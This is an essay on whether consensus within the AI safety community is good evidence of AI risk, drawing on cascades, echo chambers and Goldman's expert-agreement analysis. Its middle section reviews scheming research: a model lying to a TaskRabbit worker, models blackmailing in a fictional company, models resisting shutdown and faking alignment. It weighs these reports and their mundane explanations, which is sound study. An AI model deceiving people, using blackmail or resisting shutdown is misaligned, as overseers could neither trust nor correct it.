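Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in a 1992 paper on fads and fashions that a whole group can reach the wrong conclusion even if each member reasons well. Suppose 100 researchers judge in turn whether a danger is real. Each has a private impression with a two-in-three chance of being right, and hears the earlier researchers' verdicts but not their reasons.

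The first two researchers each announce their own impression. If they agree, the third sensibly goes along with them even if his own impression differs, because it is only one against two. The fourth knows that the third would have said the same thing either way, so she learns nothing from him and goes along for the same reason he did. Everyone after her does the same, so a group of 100 learns nothing from 98 of its members' private impressions.

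The first two people are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer. If all 100 people had written down their impressions before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this with students and coloured balls in 1997, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

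AI safety researchers publish long arguments and state their estimates as percentages, so others can see how strong their reasons are. This makes a pure cascade less likely. A career choice reveals much less about a person's reasons. A student who sees two classmates she admires leave good jobs for AI safety may follow them without learning that both had doubts.

A related problem arises when people share estimates they have already adjusted towards other people's views. Geoffrey Hinton lowered his figure because some people he respects are calmer than he is. If they hear the lower figure and take it for his independent view, they may become calmer still. A cascade can therefore run towards calm as well as worry. This may have happened in the years when hardly any senior machine learning researcher spoke about extinction, since each could see that respected colleagues weren't alarmed. Cascades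 rest on little information and break easily, which would fit how quickly the subject became respectable in 2023. But nobody has worked out who changed their mind in what order, so both stories are speculation.

### Group polarisation

People who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after talking to each other. James Stoner found an early case in 1961, when management students recommended riskier choices after group discussion. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

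Members of a close community come to share assumptions partly because of which arguments they hear from each other. Suppose six friends are slightly worried about AI. Each knows a different reason for worry, and all know the same reason for calm. After they talk for an evening, everyone knows six reasons for worry and still only one for calm. Each has learned something true, but from a lopsided selection of arguments.

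This could easily happen in an AI safety office, but the little evidence available does not clearly show it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists began by talking only to other specialists, yet they became less worried. The superforecasters started out calmer and became calmer still, as polarisation would predict. The two groups later argued with each other, so neither change can be attributed to discussion within a group alone, but the organisers' records might show how each group's views changed before they met.

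### Shared texts

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that students learn a science largely by working through standard problems. In doing so, they learn which questions to ask and what counts as an answer, often without being told.

AI safety researchers themselves offer the most detailed evidence for this mechanism. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, especially those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the older picture, an advanced AI works out how to achieve a fixed goal more or less from first principles. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that today's systems instead get most of their ability from huge amounts of training data. If such a system sought power, it might be because it had copied people, rather than because power helps with almost any goal. Bostrom had also argued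 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, makes the system want reward. Turner thought Bostrom had misunderstood the method.

Texts can also make some questions hard to see. Gillian Hadfield, another interviewee, argued that researchers with a technical background tend to treat "human values" as a list everyone could agree on. Social scientists are more likely to see norms as something people keep creating as they deal with one another. If the social scientists are right, asking how to put the correct values into a machine is a poor starting point, even if it seems natural to someone who learned the subject from *Superintelligence*. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a broader complaint, that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate, in a 2023 *Science* article excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*

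Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the early theorists, saying that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when they were writing. He thinks the best work now is all empirical. In the comments under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a LessWrong post about the interviews, one reader replied that some experiments, such as attacks on Go-playing programs, could have begun years earlier. On either account, the field has changed its methods a great deal, which would be surprising if people still strictly followed its founding texts.

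Newer fashions may have replaced them. The most popular research direction among the interviewees was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Six favoured it and two opposed it. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work on the subject in late 2025.

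### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear outside views because their sources omit those views. This can happen by accident, for example when someone gets all their news from friends who are professors of art. In an echo chamber, members hear outside views but have learned to distrust the people who hold them.

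A good opposing argument may be enough to burst a bubble, but it can make an echo chamber stronger. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches his followers that Martian ghosts control everyone outside the group, and that these outsiders will deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the leader's prediction comes true and his followers trust him more, so he doesn't need to stop them from reading newspapers.

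The fault in an echo chamber is that its members discredit people for being outsiders, however reliable those people are. Distrust alone does not make an echo chamber. Nguyen notes that an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of what people around her said. Philosophers disagree about whether a bubble is always a fault, since some bubbles mainly keep out falsehoods. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that a bubble is always a fault, and that anyone who finds themselves in one should try to get out.

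We can therefore ask of any group whether its members hear arguments from outside it, and whether they learn to distrust the people who make those arguments.

AI safety researchers vary in how much they engage with outside arguments. Eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with universities, and two thought their colleagues undervalued other disciplines. Peter McCluskey admitted he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI as hype, which is what one would expect from a bubble. But the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise the sceptics' case well. Scepticism also appears on LessWrong itself, where another commenter under the post about the interviews argued that chatbots already understand instructions and follow social norms, and called the evidence of misalignment "shaky at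 best".

There is less sign of systematic distrust. Two interviewees said that many colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers on the grounds that extinction mattered far more. Those colleagues were judging which problem was bigger, and did not accuse anyone of being dishonest or incompetent. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, explained the insularity more harshly. She suspected that rationalists had kept to themselves on purpose, to work with people who saw things their way and avoid "dumb" ones. A commenter said this did not match his experience, but that a "trauma response" to being ignored by the scientific establishment had shaped the field.

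The community also treats some outsiders as highly credible. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration with sceptics, and Scott Alexander lowered his estimate out of respect for the superforecasters. In an echo chamber, people would have found reasons to dismiss the superforecasters. AI safety looks more like a bubble that lets in some outside views than an echo chamber, although parts of it may be worse than the whole.

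Distrust is stronger towards AI companies. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, said that "we shouldn't trust industry". This distrust can be reasonable, since companies have money at stake. But no reassurance could correct it if people took every one, even from a university scientist with no such interest, as further proof that the industry had bought people off.

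Critics of the community can make the same mistake. Some say that warnings of extinction are a way to advertise powerful products, or that rich donors have paid for them. Anyone who believes this of every warning has a reason to dismiss the next one before reading it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, described one method of testing AI models as "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. His remark was partly about motives, whereas Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that most papers using the method neglected basic scientific rigour. A better paper could satisfy Krier, but it wouldn't persuade a reader who had already decided that the researchers only wanted publicity.

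The research that AI developers publish can leave out evidence of AI's downsides. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. According to the former employee, researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish, and claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Staff may still hear the case for worry from colleagues every day, so the people most likely to get a one-sided view are those who rely on the company's published research.

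### The apes that seemed to talk

The testing method that Sacks attacked looks for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. He was responding to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

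Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised an infant chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently making up a name for it. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla, Koko, had learned over 1,000 signs. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, started his own project with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and hoped Nim might one day interpret for wild apes in Africa.

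Terrace then recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers, counted Nim's signs and noted when he made them, which the others had not done. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange, with no grammar. He had probably learned that he would get food if he kept signing. Terrace published his results in 1979, and the funding for ape language research collapsed.

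Summerfield and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the researchers' excitement about the idea, their love for their animals and their desire to make a reputation. The researchers also collected impressive anecdotes without counting how often the apes signed nonsense. Above all, they never said in advance what would count as language or what more ordinary explanation they had to rule out.

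The critique finds similar faults in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A widely repeated story has GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lying to him to get past a test for robots. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and the full transcript is not public.
- **Missing controls.** In one study of models that hide their abilities, the researchers told the models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and they did. That result can't distinguish a worrying tendency from ordinary obedience.
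- **Unclear theory.** Many tests give a model two conflicting instructions inside a sinister story. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts after equally conflicting instructions would be showing the same behaviour, but nobody would find it frightening.
- **Loaded language.** One paper used the word "pretending" for a model's behaviour, and the word appears 137 times. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't a gangster, and it is hard to say what pretending means for a system that can play any role.

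The critique's remedies are mostly standard practice in psychology. Researchers should report how often a behaviour occurs as well as the most striking example. They should compare conditions that differ in only one respect, state both their theory and the more mundane explanation beforehand, and be careful with words that imply beliefs and desires. They should also register their plans in advance and work with people who expect a different result.

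### Is insularity to blame?

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a social cause. They say that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, and that concerned people may over-interpret their results. This is plausible, but they do not count the authors or compare the community's work with anyone else's.

A comparison with other AI research would have weakened the argument that groupthink explains the faults in studies of scheming. Harry Mayne, a doctoral student at Oxford, worked on a review of 445 tests of AI systems in many areas, most of them unrelated to catastrophe. The review found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring, scored it badly and claimed more than their results supported. Machine learning seems to have a general problem with experimental design, so a study of scheming could have all of these faults without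 groupthink.

Insularity might still explain the direction of the errors. If careless studies by worried researchers nearly always exaggerate the danger, and those by company researchers nearly always play it down, carelessness alone can't explain the pattern. A reviewer could check this by removing the conclusions from both kinds of paper and asking people to grade the methods.

### How safety researchers replied

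Few disputed the advice. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, called the main recommendations relatively uncontroversial and thought the real disagreement was about how widely the criticisms applied. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that the critique had lumped his work in with weaker studies. It had criticised his paper for using the word "pretending", but had also praised it for a strong control. The experiment compared two nearly identical situations that differed in whether the model had reason to think its answers would affect its training. Sören Mindermann, another safety researcher, agreed that the field needed better experimental design, but thought it also needed quick, rougher studies because the models change so fast. The critique concedes that the comparison with apes breaks down here, because chimpanzees' abilities did not improve every few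 months.

Hubinger, who had worked on several of the papers, gave the fullest reply. He accepted that controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, but argued that they matter less when the aim is to find holes in a company's safety training. If a company claims that its model never does something, one clear example refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. He had helped with a widely reported study in which models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail, and he said it had always been presented openly as a stress test. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that he had purposely made the demonstration as shocking as he could to educate people. Educating people is a legitimate aim, but readers who took the result as a measurement of normal behaviour were misled.

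Hubinger rejected the complaint about language. He argued that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to talk about what a character wants, and that the character that matters most is the helpful assistant that nearly every user meets. Better experimental controls wouldn't settle this part of the dispute, because it is philosophical.

Summerfield and colleagues disagree with people who think weak evidence should be enough when the stakes are so high. They argue that the importance of a question shouldn't change how we judge the evidence on it. For example, a hospital may isolate a patient who has a 5% chance of carrying a deadly virus, but it doesn't have to record the test as positive to do so.

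### Corrections since then

The clearest correction concerned reports that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from the models' training to finish tasks. Nanda takes the risk of extinction seriously but found a reassuring explanation, much as Terrace had undermined a result he had hoped for.

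The case appears in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper arguing that research of this kind needs stronger evidence. One of the team's own checks concerned "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples seems to make it behave badly in general. The researchers scored the same set of answers in several reasonable ways, using different AI models as judges and different cut-offs. The share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

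They then trained a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after harmful training may therefore have found little more than the effect of training on something unusual. The idea for this check came from posts on LessWrong, so forum users helped correct research that was being discussed there.

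Others have also adjusted. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges that many experiments were unrealistic and lacked hypotheses, so it looks for incidents outside the laboratory. It still concludes that the research so far points to concerning behaviour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page now lists a programme called "Science of Scheming" and describes the organisation's best-known result as something models did when "strongly nudged".

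### Does the dissent reach the core assumption?

Insiders publicly criticise almost everything about AI safety. Five of the 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, though worry about AI had helped to inspire all three. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, said the community had quite possibly harmed the world. The critics also disagree with each other. Four interviewees thought some voices in the field were too extreme, while David Krueger thought his colleagues were too afraid of sounding sensational.

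Criticism can carry professional risks, though. "Doing EA Better", a long attack on deference and uniformity, appeared anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 because its ten or so writers feared for their careers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a critical paper on existential risk studies in 2021, and Cremer said some colleagues had urged them not to publish it in case it upset funders. But both pieces appeared, and readers discussed them at length on the movement's own forum.

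A more recent split concerns Anthropic. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic employs many members of the community, so the statement is evidence that the community doesn't simply protect its own. But it criticises Anthropic for taking too many risks with a dangerous technology, which gives no reason to think the danger is small. Some signatories may still think the danger is small, since they included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long criticised predictions of AI doom.

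A few insiders question the central story, in which a misaligned AI takes over. Turner told his interviewer that many of its assumptions no longer held, because language models usually grasp what people mean. He thought an AI might take over only because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Both rejected the best-known argument but still saw a serious danger of another kind.

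The most direct challenge came from a 2023 competition in which Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. One of the six winners argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely to end up deceiving their makers about their goals by default. Another argued that human evolution, often used as an analogy in the field, gives no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control. Open Philanthropy has nevertheless continued to spend heavily on AI risk.

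Insiders occasionally question the core assumption, but far less often than they question methods, tactics and individual companies. Suppression could explain this, but so could selection. The 17 interviewees all accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk, because the interviewer chose people who worked on it. Even if the debate were perfectly free, we would expect few insiders to think the risk is small.

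It would be more revealing to see how people change their risk estimates when evidence turns out to be flawed. Many specialists were worried long before anyone tested a chatbot for scheming, so a flawed experiment gives them little reason to worry less. But anyone who raised their estimate when they heard that models were resisting shutdown should have lowered it when they read the more mundane explanation. A survey could ask the same researchers for their estimates before and after each kind of news.

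## How much should an outsider count agreement among specialists from one community?

Most people will never study AI risk closely enough to weigh the arguments themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on. Agreement among many experts seems a better reason to trust a view when they reached it separately. If 59 experts learned the subject from the same books and teachers, their agreement may be worth little more than that of two or three who came to the same view independently.

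### Five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject for herself. The problem is old. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders how someone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
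3. what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

An outsider can at least partly check interests and track records without understanding the subject. The other three are harder to use, especially when the specialists certify one another.

Specialists' arguments are hard for outsiders to judge because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. Someone who has never trained a model can follow Nick Bostrom's claim about reward and Alex Turner's objection to it and still not know who is right.

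The novice can still compare how well the experts debate. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this test needs care, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. In debates about AI, the result may also depend mostly on who has had more practice. Safety specialists have been answering the same objections for twenty years, while a professor who spends her days training models may first hear the case for worry during the debate.

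Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods they think fundamental and who knows or believes what they regard as the basic facts. A diploma in homeopathy shows that other homeopaths approve of its holder. In AI safety, a newcomer might complete a fellowship, gain admission to the AI Alignment Forum and win a grant. An outsider sees three endorsements, but they may come from people who trained together and share the same assumptions. Credentials and agreement among specialists are then nearly the same evidence, and both depend on whether the community was right to begin with.

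When specialists in a field certify one another, outsiders need some other reason to trust them. Mutual certification doesn't show that the field is unsound, since physicists certify physicists too.

### When does a second opinion add anything?

Goldman's main contribution was to say exactly when a second expert's agreement is evidence. Let H be the claim that a danger is real, X the fact that the first expert believes H, and Y the fact that the second expert believes it. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears from both should multiply her odds on H by two ratios:

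new odds = old odds × [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

P(X | H) is the probability that the first expert would believe in the danger if it were real. The last ratio compares how likely the second expert is to agree with the first if the danger is real with how likely she is to agree if it isn't. If she is equally likely to agree in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence of the danger.

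A listener might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. The first expert would warn of a real danger 80% of the time and of an imaginary one 40% of the time, so his warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on how she reached her view.

| Second expert | Chance she agrees if the danger is real | Chance she agrees if it isn't | Listener's estimate after both |
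|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Repeats him most of the time, whether or not he is right | 70% | 70% | 18% |
| Checks his reasoning and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Investigates separately and is as reliable as he is | 80% | 40% | 31% |

The second row shows that an expert can disagree with the leader fairly often and still add no evidence, if she is as likely to disagree when he is right as when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The third row shows that experts don't have to work in isolation to be independent. If a student reads *Superintelligence*, tries hard to refute it and fails, her failure is some evidence for the book, provided she would have been more likely to succeed if the book were wrong.

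The philosopher John Pollock suggested, roughly, that a novice should assume experts are independent unless she learns otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. We have specific reasons to expect this in AI safety, where many newcomers start with the same few authors.

So a small group's agreement can count for more than a large group's. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their movement's leaders for their views. By the same reasoning, an outsider should not dismiss AI safety specialists just because there are many more machine learning researchers.

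### Can followers' agreement count?

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) disagrees with Goldman that an opinion adds nothing if it depends wholly on someone else's. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, people who rely on a weather forecaster may know nothing about meteorology but be good at telling which forecasters are reliable. When sensible people choose one forecaster over another, their choice is evidence that the one they chose is reliable.

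A person's decision to follow a leader can be evidence that the leader is right. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. We think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. She says it is, which raises our estimate to 70%. We then learn that a man who knows nothing about the danger has decided to follow her. If he follows good leaders 80% of the time and useless ones 40% of the time, his decision raises our estimate to about 77%.

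However many such followers she gains, our estimate can't go above 90%, because they can only convince us that she is a good leader, and a good leader is still wrong one time in ten. People who considered following her and decided not to also count, and a single refusal would have lowered the estimate from 70% to 60%. Those people are easy to miss in AI safety. A student who reads Eliezer Yudkowsky and decides he is unreliable will probably choose another career, so surveys of the field won't include her.

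Coady's point therefore fits Goldman's formula. If followers choose their leader well, they are more likely to agree with her when she is right, so the second ratio is above 1. The disagreement is about how often real followers choose this well. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science, where most researchers rely on colleagues for much of what they believe but are well placed to judge which colleagues are competent. A safety researcher who has worked beside Paul Christiano can judge him in the same way, unlike a teenager who trusts Yudkowsky because she loved his Harry Potter story.

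Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. Her argument is easiest to follow through an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*. Three equally good students take a logic exam, and a fourth, who is stuck, looks at their answers. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad the opposite. Once the fourth student learns that Chad copied Beth, the two-to-one majority no longer seems decisive.

Lackey replies that it depends on how Chad copied. If he checked some of Beth's working, or considered whether she was good at logic before trusting her, he relied on her autonomously, and his agreement gives her answer some extra support. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and we can discount him for that reason without any rule about dependence. She thinks the number of people who rationally hold a view matters even if they all got it from one source.

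Barnett answers with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an onlooker should still think the odds are even, because there are only two methods and one of them has failed. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. Once we know what one strut-watcher thinks, we know what all of them think, so together they should count as one opinion.

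Specialists can be intelligent, careful and free to disagree, yet their agreement can count for little if they all apply the same argument to the same facts. This problem is more relevant to AI safety than the picture of a guru with obedient followers. AI safety specialists' estimates vary too widely to predict from one another, but anyone could have predicted that nearly all of them would think the risk serious, because people who don't are unlikely to take such jobs. An outsider learns most from views she would not have expected, such as a career safety researcher's conclusion that the risk is tiny.

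### How many opinions are 59 specialists worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the value of overlapping opinions. They use it, for example, to correct surveys that interview several people from the same household. If n experts each give an estimate and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the effective number of independent opinions is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each expert's error has variance v, the average of k independent estimates has an error variance of v/k. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the average of n estimates has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the formula for the effective number.

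The Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 safety leaders. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + (58 × 0.1) = 6.8, and the 59 leaders count as about 59 / 6.8 = 8.7 independent people. If the correlation is 0.5, the denominator is 30, and they count as about two. The last column gives the same calculation for the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time in the field in 2025.

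| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 59 specialists | Effective number for 1,100 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The group's effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the group grows. At a correlation of 0.5, polling the other thousand or so specialists would add about 0.03 of an independent opinion, while polling one equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full one.

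The same limit applies to other groups. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 machine learning researchers in the December 2024 survey count as 9.9 independent opinions and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament count as about 9. The three groups would then deserve almost equal weight, although one is 27 times as large as another. Differences in correlation can matter much more than differences in size. If machine learning researchers' errors had a correlation of only 0.02, because they work in more countries on more varied problems, they would count as about 48 independent opinions.

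Nobody knows the real correlations. To measure them, someone would need the same people's answers to many questions that have since been resolved, and there are no such questions about extinction. We can't infer the correlations from the spread of opinions either, because experts who share a large error can still differ widely, and experts may agree closely because they are all right. The formula also holds only if all the experts are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and we take a simple average. In a real community, a few people may know far more than the rest, and people who share an office will be more alike than people who don't.

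A more serious limitation is that the effective number measures precision, which is how much an average would vary by chance, and doesn't account for a bias that everyone shares. If 59 cooks weigh the same bag of flour on scales that all read 10% too high, their average will be very steady but 10% too high, and adding more cooks will make it steadier without correcting the error.

Selection may bias the specialists' estimate of the danger upward. If the group is made up of the people who were most worried at first, its average will be high however many of them we ask. An outsider who wants to correct for this has to lower the estimate, not just give it less weight. But she doesn't know how much to lower it, or whether the early worriers were simply better judges.

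### When does a consensus reflect knowledge?

Boaz Miller objects that Goldman's test is too hard on experts who talk to each other. In *When is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), he points out that people often reach better conclusions by arguing together, and that large research groups do better work by dividing it up, though both practices make people depend on one another. He asks instead whether knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus, just as a mouse is the best explanation for squeaks, chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard. He sets three conditions for ruling out the other explanations.

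First, the experts must agree about the same thing. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. The safety leaders' answers have a similar problem, because they all answered the same question but had different causes and outcomes in mind.

The second condition is that different kinds of evidence seem to support the view and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Safety specialists can point to theoretical arguments, experiments on current models and historical cases such as the extinction of mammoths after humans arrived. These are less independent than they look, because researchers often designed the experiments to look for what the theory predicted. The specialists stayed worried when AI turned out to learn from human writing, which the early theorists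 had not expected. Supporters can say this shows the argument doesn't depend on one kind of machine, while critics can say no discovery would have reassured the specialists.

Miller's last condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus, backed by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. If we learned that tobacco companies had funded all the research, we would stop trusting the consensus, however well the studies fitted together. A trustworthy consensus on smoking would have to include non-smokers and researchers without tobacco money. By the same standard, one on AI risk would include people with no grant from Coefficient Giving and no friends in Berkeley's AI risk community.

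A modest claim about AI risk has support from outside the safety community. About half of the machine learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and most of them have no tie to that community. This support doesn't extend to the safety leaders' median estimate of 25%, and the superforecasters reject even the 10% figure.

Even a diverse group of specialists can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that stomach acid caused ulcers. A respected scientist appeared to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were to blame, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were earning money from antacids. These influences were largely separate, but they all favored the acid theory. In 1984, Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to try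 to overturn the consensus. Similarly, academics who fear looking foolish and companies that want to sell AI could both play down a real danger without influencing each other.

Experts can also agree in public for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956 leading American geneticists wrote a report on radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists seemed divided, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. AI safety specialists don't appear to be hiding disagreements, since they publish very different estimates and criticise one another openly.

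### What can an ordinary person check?

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about what ordinary people can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that citizens can judge scientific testimony reliably without understanding the science. She thinks someone with a secondary education and a web browser can check four things:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on a scale that runs from the lay public, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally leaders of the field.
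- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- **Responsibility.** A responsible expert submits work to peer review, shares data and answers objections.
- **Consensus.** Surveys of experts, reviews of the literature and reports from bodies such as national academies show whether trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson's example of irresponsibility is someone who denies evolution and claims there are no fossils between one species and another. When a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that link a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

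This test applies to both sides of the AI debate. A sceptic fails it if they hear why a machine might resist being switched off and reply only that we can always switch it off. So does a specialist who repeats the comparison with mammoths after hearing that nobody designed humans to serve mammoths.

The scale of expertise is less helpful, because using it requires knowing which field the question belongs to. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both at the top of machine learning, and they disagree. If the field is AI safety, LeCun ranks several steps lower, but then the people at the top are the ones whose judgement is in question. Even in an established science, finding the right journals and telling a good survey of experts from a bad one takes more than a secondary education.

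Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus, and there is none on the size of the risk from AI. But suspending judgement between 1% and 25% is different from assuming the risk is zero. Citizens still have to decide what to do, and may reasonably want precautions against a disaster even if they can't determine its probability.

### Is AI risk a cognitive island?

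In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen examines the hardest cases for an outsider, which are fields where only an expert can recognise an expert. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands. They have no test of expertise that a non-expert can use, and no link to another field that has one.

Most people can't follow aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes rarely crash. They can't check particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Morality and taste in art may be true islands, because a person with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for fields that are only close to being islands, and gives high finance before the mortgage crash as a possible example.

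On an island, people can get trapped in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber without being lazy or closed-minded. A beginner whose judgement is slightly off will choose advisers who share the fault and whose teaching will make it worse. For example, a student who finds *Superintelligence* convincing might look for a mentor who seems to understand it, while a classmate who finds it silly might look for a professor who seems sensible. A few years later, each has learned a lot from a respected expert and become more certain.

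AI risk is not a single island, because outsiders can test some of it:

| Question | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| How fast is AI improving? | Whether dated forecasts come true |
| Do current models deceive people or resist shutdown? | Whether researchers with no ties to the community get the same results |
| Do today's safety measures work? | Whether a model does things its maker said it would refuse to do |
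| Would a system that surpasses people at nearly everything escape control? | Very little in advance, because results from weaker systems may not carry over |
| How bad would it be if AI held all the power and everyone lived well? | Almost nothing, because this is a moral question |

AI safety also has links to other fields that help outsiders judge it. Hundreds of millions of people can try chatbots trained with human feedback, and the success of that method is good evidence that some safety researchers understand machine learning. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict an AI takeover, just as a successful nuclear test gave the scientists at Livermore little evidence about whether deterrence would work.

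Goldman notes that a claim novices can't check now may become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. But if AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to confirm the prediction, and if humanity reaches 2100 safely, that won't refute someone who put the risk at 25%. The central claim about AI is therefore almost impossible for outsiders to check, although they can check many of the claims around it.

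### What each group lacks

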